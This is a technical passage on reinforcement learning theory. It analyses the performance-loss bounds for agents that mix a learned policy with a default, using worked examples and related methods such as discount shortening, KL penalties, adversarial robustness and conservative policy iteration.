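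The actions tie, so a greedy agent may choose a2 every time. The tie is not essential, since rewards of 0.899 and −0.899 would make a2 look strictly better and hardly change the loss. If a2 is the learned action, the average reward per step is −0.9(1−α) and the mixture's value is −9(1−α).

| α | v_α | Value of the agent's mixture | Bias: αL/(1−γ) | Error term: 2(1−α)γδ/(1−γ) | Actual loss: 9 minus the mixture's value |
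|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | −9 | 0 | 18 | 18 |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | −4.5 | 4.5 | 9 | 13.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 9 |

In every row the two terms add up to the actual loss. In general the loss is 9 + 9(1−α) = 18 − 9α, and the bound is 9α + 18(1−α), which also equals 18 − 9α.

This is stronger than having a separate example for each term, because a sum of two tight bounds can be loose if no problem reaches both at once. The result also holds for non-uniform defaults. If the default picks a2 with probability p, then L = 1.8p, and the loss and the bound both equal 18αp + 18(1−α). For larger L, one can add a third, worse action that only the default picks. So no smaller formula in α, γ, L and δ alone can hold for every MDP.

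### What the worst case leaves out

The two-state problem is unusual in that the default does equal damage in every state, the errors mislead the agent in every state, and no action takes the agent anywhere better. Most problems are less uniform. To see what this changes, apply the identity from the proof of Proposition 3 to an optimal policy and the agent's mixture. Let G(s) = v*(s) − q*(s,π̂(s)) be the shortfall of the learned action. The agent's loss from any starting state is then exactly

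the expected discounted sum of αL(s) + (1−α)G(s) over the states it visits

The bound follows if we replace L(s) and G(s) by their largest possible values and assume that the agent incurs them at every step forever.

In the doctors' example, the bias bound is far larger than the actual loss. The usual practice does serious damage in only one state, where it changes the reward from 1 to −1 per step. With γ = 0.99 this makes L = 198, so at α = 0.1 the bound is 1,980. But the patient passes through that state at most once, and recommending the ordinary optimal policy loses about 17.6 from the start.

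The best policy to mix with the usual practice avoids that state and loses only about 0.1, yet its bias bound is the same. If v̂ is an estimate of v* instead of v_α, with error η, then G(s) is at most 2γη, and the exact formula gives the bound of Theorem 4 with η in place of δ. An agent that ignores the default while learning therefore gets the same guarantee, for the same size of error, as one that accounts for it. The bound does not reflect the real benefit of accounting for the default.

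The factor 1−α can also understate how much a default helps. For the agent that walks into a wall next to the goal, a default with α = 0.1 removes about 92% of the loss, although the error term shrinks by only 10%. The loss falls this much because the default has to act only once to move the agent past the error.

Mixing in the default can also increase the loss due to errors. Suppose that an agent's estimates are exact along its usual route and wrong everywhere else. Without the default, the agent never leaves the route and loses nothing to errors. A random default pushes it off the route, into states where it makes bad choices. The loss due to errors then rises with α, at least at first, while the bound on that loss falls.

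Even without a default, the size of the largest error is a poor guide to how much the agent loses. In the cliff maze with γ = 0.99, an error of δ = 0.02 gives a bound of 3.96 on the loss, although no agent there can lose more than 2. Errors of this size might make the agent take the detour instead of the edge path and lose about 0.02. But neighbouring squares on the path differ in value by less than 0.01, so errors of the same size in other squares could make the agent walk back and forth between two neighbouring squares forever and lose about 0.86.

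Errors often do no harm. Shani and colleagues note in Proposition 15 that, with finitely many states and actions, the greedy policy is exactly π_α once δ is below some threshold. Errors cannot change a choice when the value of the best action exceeds that of the next best by more than 2γδ. In the two-state example, errors can still change the choice however small δ is, because the rewards are ±γδ and the gap is therefore exactly as large as the errors can overcome.

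In *Action-Gap Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning*, Farahmand (2011) used the action gap, the best action's lead in value over the next best, to explain why agents often perform almost optimally even though their value estimates are still far off. He proved that the expected loss of a greedy policy is at most of order (error)^(1+ζ), where ζ ≥ 0 is larger when small gaps are rarer. With ζ = 1, an estimate that is ten times more accurate reduces the bound on the loss a hundredfold, while the classical bound would fall only tenfold.

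When actions are continuous, such as steering angles, there is no gap, because some actions are always almost as good as the best one. *Fast Convergence of Policy Regret in Learning Stochastic Optimal Control* (Wang, Blanchet and Glynn, 2026) replaces the gap with two properties: how fast the true value falls as the action moves away from the best one, and how smoothly the estimation error varies between similar actions. An error that is nearly the same for all nearby actions barely changes which of them has the highest estimated value. If the true value falls off quadratically, the error varies smoothly enough, and few of the visited states are exceptions, then an estimation error that shrinks like 1/√n with n observations leads to a loss that shrinks like 1/n. Ignoring constants, 10,000 observations would then give an estimation error of 0.01 and a loss of 0.0001.

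Designers also seldom know the maximum error. They usually fit the value function by regression, which keeps the average error small over the states in the training data. Lesner and Scherrer (2018), in *Tight Performance Bounds for Approximate Modified Policy Iteration with Non-Stationary Policies*, call the reliance on the maximum norm a practical limitation of such bounds. They also give a bound based on average errors, which adds coefficients for how much the states the agent may reach differ from those in the data. If the agent can reach states that the data never covered, these coefficients can be infinite, in which case the bound guarantees nothing.

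Lesner and Scherrer also treat algorithms that make a fresh error of up to ε at every iteration. The loss can then approach 2γε/(1−γ)², or 19,800ε at γ = 0.99. This bound is tight, although many researchers consider it too pessimistic for practice. The problem that attains it is a long chain of states in which the errors move one state further along at every iteration, always to where they do the most damage. There is no particular reason to expect regression errors to follow this pattern.

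*A Convergence Framework for Deep V-Learning* (Kolomeytsev, 2026) considers agents that explore while they learn, and bounds the average loss over starting states instead of the worst. The algorithm fits its value function to the outcomes of the actions the agent took, including the exploratory ones. Its targets therefore average over exploration, as T_α does, and differ from those of T even with unlimited data. Kolomeytsev counts this difference as one of six separate errors, which also include errors from fitting and action selection. The action-selection error again shrinks faster than the estimation error when small action gaps are rare, and the paper proves that the exponent cannot be improved.

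Singh and Yee warn that a small loss in discounted reward does not guarantee success either. With γ = 0.9, a goal with reward 1 that lies 50 steps away has a discounted value of only about 0.005 at the start, so an agent that never reaches it loses almost nothing by this measure.

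## Calculation: what the bound says about choosing alpha and the default

Theorem 4 looks like a recipe for choosing α, because one of its terms rises with α and the other falls. Collecting the terms that contain α gives

bound = [2γδ + α(L − 2γδ)]/(1−γ)

If L and δ stay the same while α varies, the bound is a straight line in α, so it is lowest at one of the ends. To minimize it, a designer would never use the default if L > 2γδ and always use it if L < 2γδ. If the two are equal, every α gives the same bound. No fixed values of L and δ make α = 0.1 the single best choice.

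The threshold compares L, the most that one default step can lose, with 2γδ, the most that one greedy choice can lose when the estimate is off by δ. In the two-state problem from the proof, L is 0.9 and 2γδ is 1.8, and the actual loss, 18 − 9α, is indeed smallest at α = 1.

The right side of the comparison, and therefore the threshold for L, depends on what the agent estimates. Singh and Yee show that an agent whose action values are accurate to within δ can lose 2δ per choice instead of 2γδ, because the errors are no longer discounted by one step. If the agent uses state values but also misjudges every reward by up to κ, it can lose 2γδ + 2κ.

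L < 2γδ does not establish that the default is the better policy, because L is a loss that occurs in some state, whereas 2γδ is only an upper limit that the learned policy may never come near. The lecture notes *Upper bounds on policy loss* (2023) call the classical bound built on this limit "quite likely" loose. In the cliff maze with γ = 0.99, the random default has L ≈ 0.47, which puts the threshold at δ ≈ 0.24. With any larger error, a designer who minimised the bound would choose the random default. The bound for that policy is about 47, but no agent can lose more than 2 in this maze. Both ends of the line are then far above any possible loss, so comparing them does not help the designer choose between the policies.

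### When the error shrinks as α grows

The straight line depends on δ staying the same, but δ is the error in v_α, and v_α changes with α. If the error shrinks as the default makes more of the decisions, an intermediate α can be best.

Assume, for illustration, that δ(α) = (1−α)δ0. This is an assumption and not a result from the 2019 paper. The bound becomes

[αL + 2γδ0(1−α)²]/(1−γ)

Setting the bound's derivative with respect to α to zero gives α = 1 − L/(4γδ0) when L is below 4γδ0; otherwise the best α is 0. With γ = 0.9, δ0 = 1 and L = 1.8, the best α is 0.5.

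| α | Bias term | Bound if δ stays at 1 | Bound if δ = 1 − α |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 18 | 18 |
| 0.25 | 4.5 | 18 | 14.6 |
| 0.5 | 9 | 18 | 13.5 |
| 0.75 | 13.5 | 18 | 14.6 |
| 1 | 18 | 18 | 18 |

When might something like this hold? Suppose the default is an old controller with years of records, so the agent knows T^π0 exactly, but its version of T is wrong by up to ε each time it applies it. Let d be the distance between v_α and the estimate that the agent ends up with. The default's share of the update adds no error of its own, so

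d ≤ (1−α)(ε + γd) + αγd = (1−α)ε + γd

and d ≤ (1−α)ε/(1−γ). That is the assumed form, with δ0 = ε/(1−γ), though as an upper limit on the error.

An agent that knows the default less well still has some error δ1 at α = 1. If δ falls in a straight line from δ0 = 1 to δ1 = 0.5 in the same example, the best α is still 0.5 but the bound only comes down to 15.75. More generally, an intermediate α is sure to beat both ends if

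2γδ(1) < L < 2γ[δ(0) + k]

where k is the rate at which the error falls as α starts to rise from 0. The left inequality means that the bound improves when α drops a little below 1, and the right one that it improves when α rises a little above 0.

Under the original assumption, the best α is 0.75 for δ0 = 2, 0.5 for δ0 = 1, and 0 once δ0 falls to 0.5. The weight on the default should therefore shrink as the estimate improves, and keeping α above 0 permanently makes sense only if some of the error is permanent.

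Fox, Pakman and Tishby (2015), in *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates*, observed a similar pattern in small grid mazes. They compared Q-learning with a variant whose update averages over the actions of a fixed random policy instead of taking the maximum. The variant did better at first and worse later, because the maximum mostly picks out noise when there is little data, and the average keeps pulling the estimates towards the values of a poor policy even when there is plenty. Their own algorithm starts close to the averaging update and shifts towards the maximum as samples accumulate. These results concern how to learn values; the random policy's share of the agent's actions was chosen separately.

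### A related bound with its minimum in the middle

Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, proved a bound in which the error term really does shrink as the bias grows. Their agent simplifies its problem by planning with a discount factor γ below the true one, γ_eval, so it cares less about distant rewards. If it estimates the transitions from n samples of each action in each state, its loss is, with high probability, at most

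R_max(γ_eval − γ)/[(1−γ_eval)(1−γ)] + an error term that grows with γ and shrinks like 1/√n

The error term grows with γ partly because more policies could be optimal. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts, so, barring ties, the same policy is optimal whatever the transitions are. When γ is close to 1, almost any policy is optimal for some set of transitions, so an agent with few samples can easily pick one that fits only the noise in its data.

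In simulations with 1,000 random problems of ten states and two actions each, the loss was U-shaped in γ. The γ with the lowest loss moved towards the true value of 0.99 as the number of samples per action rose from 2 to 20. *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lefebvre and Durand, 2025) reports that a short horizon may help particularly when the agent cannot see the full state.

Lowering the discount factor closely resembles mixing in a default policy. A step in the proof by Jiang and colleagues shows that planning at 0.9 ranks all policies exactly as planning at 0.99 would if, 91% of the time, the agent collected its reward but stayed where it was. That is nearly a surrogate decision process whose default is to stand still. *Comparison and Unification of Three Regularization Methods in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses the same framework to treat a Bayesian prior on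 the transitions as another way of regularising the estimated transition matrix. With the usual Dirichlet prior, the agent plans with a weighted average of the observed transition frequencies and the prior's. A prior worth 10 observations has a weight of one half after 10 real observations and 1% after 990, so its influence shrinks without a schedule for reducing it.

Shani and colleagues see two advantages in their method over a lower discount factor. First, the bias from mixing depends on L(s), a local quantity that a designer may be able to estimate, whereas the bias from a lower discount factor depends on the problem as a whole. In the bound of Jiang and colleagues, planning at 0.9 instead of 0.99 can lower the value by up to 90 R_max out of a possible 100, whatever the problem. Second, Proposition 3 shows that removing the default after training never hurts an exact α-optimal policy,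 while a policy planned with a lower discount factor may do worse under the true one. But the 2019 paper has no counterpart to the error term that shrinks with simplification, and that term would be the reason to choose an intermediate α.

### Where the loss comes from, state by state

The proof section stated an exact formula for the agent's loss. Its derivation takes only a few lines and also covers a mixing probability α(s) that varies by state.

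Let ρ be the policy that follows the default with probability α(s) and the learned policy π̂ otherwise. The identity behind Proposition 3 (Lemma 11 in the 2019 paper), with an optimal policy in the role of π, is

v^ρ − v* = Σ γ^t (P^ρ)^t (T^ρ v* − v*), summed over t = 0, 1, 2, …

Since ρ is a mixture, T^ρ v* is (1−α(s)) T^π̂ v* + α(s) T^π0 v* in state s. The drop from v* to T^π0 v* is L(s), and the drop from v* to T^π̂ v* is G(s), the shortfall of the learned action. Reversing the signs gives

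v* − v^ρ = Σ γ^t (P^ρ)^t [α(s)L(s) + (1−α(s))G(s)]

The agent loses some value in every state it visits, and its total loss is the discounted sum of these losses. Each state's loss is calculated assuming optimal play after the current step, but the sum is over the states that the agent reaches with its flawed mixture.

G(s) is at most 2γη if the agent acts greedily on an estimate of v* with error η, so an agent that ignores the default while learning has the guarantee of Theorem 4 with η in place of δ. Planning around the default therefore gives a better guarantee only if the agent estimates v_α more accurately than v*, so that δ is smaller than η.

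Shani and colleagues leave open whether their surrogate problem is easier to solve than the original. General theory is unlikely to show that it is, because the surrogate is itself an MDP with the same states, actions and discount factor, so any guarantee that depends only on those gives the same error for both. *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (Dann, Mansour and colleagues, 2022) bounds how many samples an agent needs when it explores with simple random noise, and identifies a property of the problem that makes such exploration work. But those results concern how well the noise gathers data, not whether v_α is easier to estimate than v*.

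The sum of charges shows that planning for the default can help by changing which states the agent visits. In the cliff maze with α = 0.1, an agent with exact knowledge of v* walks along the edge. Its G(s) is zero everywhere, but it incurs a charge of αL(s) ≈ 0.05 on each of ten edge squares. Allowing for the chance that it has already fallen, these charges add up to about 0.4. An agent that plans for the default takes the detour. Judged by v*, that is a mistake with a charge of 0.02, but afterwards the agent incurs only about 0.001 per square, plus a little when a random step takes it back to the edge. Its total is roughly 0.05.

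### A cliff with one dangerous square

Three squares, A, B and C, lie in a row before a goal. A step forward leads from A to B, from B to C, and from C to the goal, which gives a reward of 1 and ends the attempt. In A and C, a step sideways hits a wall and leaves the agent where it is. In B, a step sideways takes the agent over a cliff, which gives a reward of −1 and ends the attempt. The default policy steps forward or sideways with equal probability, and γ = 0.99.

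The agent's estimate of v* is exact in A and B but too high in C, at 1.02 instead of 1. Staying in C therefore looks worth 0.99 × 1.02 ≈ 1.01, which is more than the reward of 1 for finishing, so the agent keeps walking into the wall forever.

| Square | v*(s) | L(s), default | G(s), learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.980 | 0.005 | 0 |
| B | 0.990 | 0.995 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 0.005 | 0.010 |

Walking into the wall once lowers the return by only 0.01, but the agent does it at every step, so the losses from A add up to 0.98, the whole value of the task.

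Here L = 0.995 and 2γη ≈ 0.04, so the bound is smallest at α = 0. Actual performance is very different. The next table gives the value of starting in A when the learned policy is fixed and only the use of the default changes.

| How the default acts | Value from A |
|---|---|
| Never | 0 |
| Always, in every square | −0.01 |
| With α = 0.12 in every square | 0.74 |
| With α = 0.12 in A and C, never in B | 0.85 |
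| Always in A and C, never in B | 0.96 |
| Always in C, never in A or B | 0.97 |
| (Optimal policy) | 0.98 |

The best constant mixing probability is about 0.12, so an intermediate α can be best even when the estimate doesn't change with α. An intermediate α works here because the learned policy goes wrong in square C and the default is dangerous in square B. A small α gets the agent out of C fairly quickly, with a modest risk of falling in B.

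### Why switching beats a constant mix, given enough knowledge

The best row in the table is a switching rule. In general, for any fixed learned policy and any fixed default, some switching rule always does at least as well as every constant α, from every starting state. This is because limiting the actions in each state to "follow the learned policy" and "follow the default" gives another MDP, and a finite MDP always has an optimal policy that picks a single action in each state.

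Finding that rule is harder, because the choice of policy in one state also affects which states the agent visits next. Using the default wherever L(s) < G(s) makes the charge in each state as small as possible, and it works in the example, where it selects only C. But L(s) and G(s) both assume optimal play afterward, so this rule can fail when the agent makes mistakes later. Suppose the default leads to a state worth 1 under optimal play, but both policies make a mistake there and get nothing, while the learned policy leads to a guaranteed 0.8. The default has the smaller charge, so the rule selects it, and the agent gets 0 instead of 0.8.

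One fix is to compare the return each policy would get if it stayed in control permanently. *Oracle-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Max Value Ensembles* (2024) calls a policy "max-following" if in every state it acts like the available policy with the highest value there. In the three-square example, the learned policy has value 0 everywhere because it always ends up stuck. The default has value 0.99 in C and slightly less than 0 in A and B. Max-following therefore uses the default only in C and gets a return of 0.97, although neither policy alone has a positive value from A. *Policy Improvement via Imitation of Multiple Oracles* (2020) contains a similar case, in which two policies have equal, suboptimal returns and switching between them is optimal.

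Max-following needs the value functions of both policies, which the agent must also estimate. Ties are another problem because different ways of breaking them can lead to different returns.

Using G(s) directly is hardly easier, because an agent that knew exactly where its learned policy was wrong could correct it and would not need a default. A designer is more likely to have a single figure η for the error in every state, and in that case switching between the policies does not improve the worst-case bound. The best rule under that bound uses the default where L(s) < 2γη and the learned policy elsewhere. The largest remaining term in the bound is then the smaller of L and 2γη, which a constant α of 0 or 1 also achieves. In the example, the bound is 3.96 either way.

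It helps to know roughly how much the actions differ in value in each state. In B, stepping forward is better than stepping sideways by 1.99, and errors of 0.02 cannot reverse that. The learned policy is therefore certain to be right in B, and the default could only do harm there. In C, the difference is 0.01, and the errors can easily reverse it. With this information, the designer can reduce the largest charge to 0.005 and the bound to 0.5. Fox and colleagues similarly argue that errors do the most damage when the gap between two actions is about as large as the noise. If the gap is much larger, the agent seldom confuses the actions, and if it is much smaller, the agent loses little by confusing them. They also warn that errors can spread from state to state through the updates, so that even an action with a large disadvantage may come to look best.

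### Prior knowledge in the choice of π0 and α(s)

A designer usually knows more about the default than about the errors, and can use that knowledge through Proposition 14 of the 2019 paper, which bounds the bias by max α(s)L(s)/(1−γ) for a state-dependent α(s). To keep α(s)L(s) within a limit B in every state, the designer sets α(s) to B/L(s), or to 1 if that ratio exceeds 1. In the three-square example, a limit of 0.0025 allows α = 0.5 in squares A and C but only about 0.0025 in square B. Shani and colleagues tried a rougher version in a maze by lowering α near a known danger.

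Strictly speaking, L(s) depends on v*, which nobody knows in advance. A rough idea of it is often enough, because the important distinction is between mistakes that the agent can undo at little cost and mistakes that it cannot. The proof of Proposition 14 also contains a cruder limit that requires no values except the largest reward:

L(s) ≤ D0(s) R_max/(1−γ)

Here D0(s) is the sum of the absolute differences between the default's action probabilities and an optimal policy's in state s. If the default picks the single best action 99% of the time, D0(s) is 0.02, and at γ = 0.99 following the default for one step lowers the value by at most 2R_max. If the default chooses randomly among four actions, D0(s) is 1.5, and the limit is useless because it exceeds the largest possible value. A designer can therefore rely on the limit only when confident that the default is nearly optimal in that state.

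Changing the default can achieve more than lowering α(s). Suppose the default in the example always steps forward in B and remains random in A and C. L then falls from 0.995 to 0.005, well below 2γη = 0.04, so the bound is smallest at α = 1. Always following this default gives a value of 0.96. This default also protects the agent if the learned policy's error is in B. If the random default were instead switched off in B, a learned policy that wrongly stepped sideways there would go over the cliff every time, giving a value of −0.99 from A. Lowering α(s) removes the default's mistakes but keeps the agent's own, which contribute a term of (1−α(s))G(s).

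Suppose the designer wrongly believes that the cliff is next to A, and so switches the random default off there and lets it act all the time in B and C. The value from A is then −0.01, slightly worse than with no default at all. If the designer has the same belief but sets α = 0.12 in B and C, the value is 0.74, practically the same as for the uniform mix. A small α limits the damage from a wrong belief about the default, but it also limits the benefit from a correct one.

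Fox and colleagues give similar advice about the fixed policy in their algorithm, which they call the prior. It should express everything the designer knows and nothing more, because an incorrect prior can hinder learning. For example, a designer who knows that walking into walls is usually bad should make such moves less likely without ruling them out.

A switching rule for a physical machine requires more decisions. In *SafeExplorer*, Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026) consider legged robots that learn to walk while a separate recovery policy takes over whenever the robot leaves a safe region, so α(s) is 0 inside the region and 1 outside. The designer has to supply the recovery policy, a measure of how far the robot is from standing upright, and the distance at which control changes hands. That distance grows during training, so the learned policy controls the robot over a larger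 region.

They also bound how much the return can change if the robot later has to do without the recovery policy:

2r_max β/(1−γ)²

where r_max is the largest reward in absolute size and β is the discounted share of time that the learned policy, acting alone, would spend outside the region. Like the simulation lemma, this formula allows for the worst possible consequences of every step on which the two policies differ. It is informative only if β is below 1−γ, or 1% at γ = 0.99. Nor can the designer read β off the training data, because the recovery policy takes over as soon as the robot leaves the region.

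The recovery policy may be unreliable. On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, 8.7% of its interventions ended in a fall. L(s) should include these falls. A designer who assumes that the recovery policy always works will underestimate L(s) in the states where the switching rule relies on that policy.

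## Other theorems: what changes when the default is used differently

Theorem 4 covers a default that acts with a fixed probability α, regardless of the action the agent would have chosen. Other ways of using a default include adding noise to the learned action, shortening the agent's horizon, penalising the agent for departing from the default, and training it against an opponent. The default can also be the agent's previous policy, or a baseline that the learned policy must not fall below. Most of these methods have bounds with a bias term and an error term, but the quantities in those terms differ, and some are much easier to know in advance than others.

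### Gaussian noise around the learned action

In continuous control, for example when an agent sets motor torques, exploration usually means adding Gaussian noise to the learned action. The noise has a fixed standard deviation in each dimension of the action, and the agent learns the mean. Theorem 8 of Shani and colleagues bounds the loss of such an agent by

𝓛‖σ‖/[2(1−γ)²] + γδ min(d/2, 2)/(1−γ)

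Here ‖σ‖ is the sum of the standard deviations, and 𝓛 = (1−γ)L_r + γL_pR_max. L_r bounds how fast the reward can change with the action, and L_p does the same for the transition probabilities. The value error δ is for the best noisy policy, and d is the largest distance, in standard deviations, between the learned mean action and the best one.

Both constants in this formula are too small. In a problem with one state and a reward of 1 − |a|, or 0 if |a| exceeds 1, the best action is 0. Noise with σ = 0.1 moves the action by 0.08 on average and so reduces the reward by 0.08 per step, but the bias term is only 0.05. The paper's appendix has √(2/π) ≈ 0.80 in place of ½, which gives the correct 0.08.

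The factor d/2 comes from confusing two definitions of the distance between distributions. The error term relies on Proposition 13, which adds up the absolute differences between two policies' action probabilities. For two normal distributions one standard deviation apart, that sum is 0.77, more than d/2 = 0.5. The inequality used in the proof bounds half the sum by d/2, so the factor should be min(d, 2).

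With this correction, noise lowers the error term only if the learned and best means are less than two standard deviations apart. If σ = 0.2 and the means differ by 0.1, the term is a quarter of the classical 2γδ/(1−γ). If they differ by 0.4, noise doesn't reduce it. A fixed default guarantees the factor 1−α whatever the agent has learned, whereas the reduction from noise depends on d, which depends on the unknown best action.

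The bias term can also be much larger than the actual bias, because it is derived by assuming that values change with the action at the fastest possible rate. The proof first bounds the loss from taking one noisy optimal action and acting optimally afterwards, which is the counterpart of L(s). If the action value falls off quadratically around its peak, as v* − c(a − a*)²/2, this loss is cσ²/2. Halving the noise then cuts the actual bias to a quarter, but only halves the theorem's bias term.

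Removing the noise after training can make the agent worse, although removing a fixed default from an exact α-optimal policy never does. Shani and colleagues show this with a one-state problem whose reward has two equal peaks, near −1 and 1, and a dip between them. With σ = 1, the best mean is 0, in the middle of the dip, because the noise often moves the action towards one of the peaks. The agent receives about 0.233 per step with the noise. Without it, the agent always takes the action 0 and receives about 0.208. It would receive 0.288 if it aimed at either peak instead.

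Reducing σ moderately would have helped, since the reward rises to 0.242 at σ ≈ 0.71 and falls only below that. Proposition 3 has no counterpart here because the learned mean maximises the average value of the actions around it, and the mean action itself may have a low value. Under random mixing, by contrast, the agent always picks the action that is best when carried out.

### A lower discount factor

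An agent with a lower discount factor γ′ has no default policy, but it accepts a bias for a similar reason. The bound of Jiang and colleagues described earlier applies to agents with few samples. Petrik and Scherrer, in *Biasing Approximate Dynamic Programming with a Lower Discount Factor*, consider agents that cannot represent the value function exactly. They assume that each round of the algorithm adds an error of up to a fraction ε of the largest possible value, R_max/(1−γ′). The loss under the true discount factor γ is then at most

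R_max(γ−γ′)/[(1−γ)(1−γ′)] + 2γ′εR_max/(1−γ′)³

The bias has the same form as in Jiang and colleagues' bound. The error term falls steeply as γ′ decreases, so the minimum is often in the middle, at

γ′ = 1 + 2ε − √((1+2ε)² − (1−2ε))

This is below γ whenever ε exceeds (1−γ)²/[2(1+2γ)], or about 0.002 at γ = 0.9. For R_max = 10, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the formula gives γ′ ≈ 0.77, which lowers the bound from 180 to about 69. The original bound of 180 is uninformative because no policy can lose more than 100 in this problem.

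Petrik and Scherrer tested the idea on Tetris, where every cleared line counts equally and the natural discount factor is 1. With discount factors between 0.84 and 0.88, their algorithm cleared a little over 20,000 lines per game, compared with about 4,000 at a discount factor of 1. The averages come from 10 learning runs with 100 games each.

They doubt that their bound explains this result. The true loss can grow no faster than 1/(1−γ′), because the values grow no faster, but the error term in the bound grows like 1/(1−γ′)³. Lowering the discount factor therefore shrinks the bound on the error, but may shrink the error itself much less.

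Their other explanation is that rewards in Tetris are sparse. A row has ten squares and a piece fills four, so a player clears a line every 2.5 moves on average, while approximation errors occur at every move. If we ignore a correction for rewards that arrive early, reducing the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.9 therefore gives a bias of at most about 36 lines instead of 90. This argument is also weak, because in their worked example with a true discount factor of 0.99, the bounds predict an improvement only if ε is at least 0.4. With one line every 2.5 moves, the approximation error would then be about as large as the whole value function.

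They recommend using the theory to pick a starting discount factor and then searching for the one that performs best. This is practical because only one number needs tuning.

### A penalty for departing from the default

A designer can also let the agent choose every action and charge it for departing from the default. The usual charge in state s is τ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log[π(a|s)/π0(a|s)] over the actions that the learned policy takes. The best policy under this penalty gives each action a probability proportional to

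π0(a|s) exp(q(s,a)/τ)

where q(s,a) includes the penalties on later steps. When τ is very large, the agent copies the default. As τ approaches zero, it becomes greedy. G-learning, the algorithm that Fox, Pakman and Tishby tested in grid mazes, uses this penalty and weakens it as samples accumulate.

A bound like Theorem 4's follows in a few steps. An agent that always picks an optimal action a* incurs a penalty of τ log(1/π0(a*|s)) in state s. Let K be the largest value of log(1/π0(a*|s)) over all states. The best penalised value is then at most τK/(1−γ) below v*, which bounds the bias.

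Now suppose that the estimate of this penalised value is off by up to δ, so that the action values are off by up to γδ. The best penalised value in a state is τ log Σ π0(a|s) exp(q(s,a)/τ). This is a smooth function of the action values, and its slopes are the probabilities that the agent should use. Its curvature is at most 1/τ, so using slopes computed from the wrong action values loses at most (γδ)²/(2τ) per step. Altogether, the loss is at most

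[τK + γ²δ²/(2τ)]/(1−γ)

For a fixed δ, an intermediate penalty minimizes the bound here, whereas an intermediate α is never the single best choice in Theorem 4. The minimum is at τ = γδ/√(2K), where the bound equals γδ√(2K)/(1−γ). This is lower than the greedy agent's bound of 2γδ/(1−γ) if K is below 2, that is, if the default gives an optimal action a probability of more than e^(−2), or 13.5%, in every state. The best τ is proportional to δ, which supports weakening the penalty as the estimate improves.

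In the two-state problem from the proof of Theorem 4, with γ = 0.9, δ = 1 and a uniform default, K is log 2 and the bound falls to 10.6 at τ ≈ 0.76. The misleading estimate makes both actions look equally good, so the penalised agent chooses each one half the time and loses 9, while a greedy agent can lose 18.

The method needs a default that does not rule out the right action, a*. If π0(a*|s) = 0, then K is infinite and the agent never takes a* in state s, however good it looks. With fixed mixing, the agent can still take a* with probability 1−α.

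### An opponent instead of a default

A designer may not know what will interfere with the agent. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, replace the default with an adversary that takes over with probability α and picks the worst action. The agent looks for the policy with the highest value against this adversary. The best value is the one that the operator

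(1−α) max q(s,a) + α min q(s,a)

leaves unchanged, where q is computed from the value function in the usual way and the maximum and minimum are over actions. Many games against an opponent require random play, but here a deterministic policy is enough, because the agent and the adversary never act at the same moment.

Tessler and colleagues leave the error analysis of their learning algorithm to later work. For a greedy policy with a known value error, however, the proof of Theorem 4 still works with min q in place of the default's average. This gives

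αL_worst/(1−γ) + 2(1−α)γδ/(1−γ)

where δ is the error in the value against the adversary and L_worst is the largest value of v*(s) − min q*(s,a) over all states. The guarantee holds for every default that acts with probability α, because no default can do worse than the adversary. It also holds if nothing interferes, since the agent's own action is never worse than the adversary's.

This protection makes the agent more cautious. On the edge of the cliff, L_worst is about 1.86, compared with L(s) ≈ 0.47 for the random default. With α = 0.1, an agent walking ten steps along the edge has a 65% chance of falling, compared with 22% with the random default. Even on the row above, two consecutive interventions can push it off.

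Tessler and colleagues also study an adversary that changes every action slightly, so the environment executes (1−α)a + αā, where ā is the adversary's action. They compare this averaging to a constant force, such as the extra weight of a robot that is heavier than expected, and random takeovers to a sudden push. With averaging, the agent may have to act randomly. Suppose actions lie between −1 and 1, α is ½, and the reward is the size of the executed action. The adversary can cancel any fixed action and reduce the reward to zero. If the agent instead picks 1 or −1 with equal probability, its average reward is ½ whatever the adversary does. Averaging with a fixed engineered controller is a milder case, in which the variance from the learned action shrinks with the square of its weight.

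In simulated robot tasks, training against an adversary improved performance even without disturbances. This fits the idea that the adversary reduces sensitivity to errors. But the bound does not predict the improvement, because L_worst is at least as large as L for any default.

### The previous policy as the default

In conservative policy iteration, which Sham Kakade and John Langford introduced in 2002, the default is the policy that the agent already follows. Given a candidate π′ that looks better than the current policy π, the agent moves only part of the way:

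π_new = (1−η)π + ηπ′

Let g(s) be the gain from following π′ for one step in s and π afterwards, let ḡ be its discounted average over the states that π visits, and let M be its largest absolute value. The identity behind Proposition 3 shows that the new policy's total gain is η times the discounted sum of g(s) over the states that the new policy visits. These may differ from the states that π visits. But with probability (1−η)^t, the agent has not followed π′ at all in the first t steps, and in that case its state has the same distribution as under π. Adding up the worst possible effect of the remaining cases gives

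gain ≥ [η/(1−γ)] × [ḡ − 2ηγM/(1−γ+γη)]

For small η, the positive part grows in proportion to η and the deduction in proportion to η², so a small enough step always helps if ḡ is positive. Choosing η = ḡ(1−γ)/(4γM) guarantees a gain of at least ḡ²/(8γM). At γ = 0.99, with ḡ = 0.1 and M = 1, η is about 0.00025 and the guaranteed gain is about 0.0013. The method has no permanent bias because the default changes after every step, but progress is slow.

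The agent needs an accurate estimate of ḡ, which is an average. A large error in one rarely visited state hardly affects the estimate, whereas δ in Theorem 4 would include that error in full. But ḡ also gives little weight to possible improvements in states that the current policy seldom reaches, so the agent may stop at a poor policy because it never visits the states where a better one would earn more.

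Tessler and colleagues update their adversary similarly, by mixing its old policy with the most damaging response. Each round multiplies the distance to the correct value by at most 1−η+γη. With γ = 0.99 and η = 0.1, a tenfold reduction takes about 2,300 rounds, compared with 230 for full updates. They expect the gradual version to be less sensitive to errors, but point out that the analysis of conservative policy iteration does not carry over, because a small change in the adversary can completely change the agent's best reply and therefore the states it visits.

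### A baseline that the new policy must match

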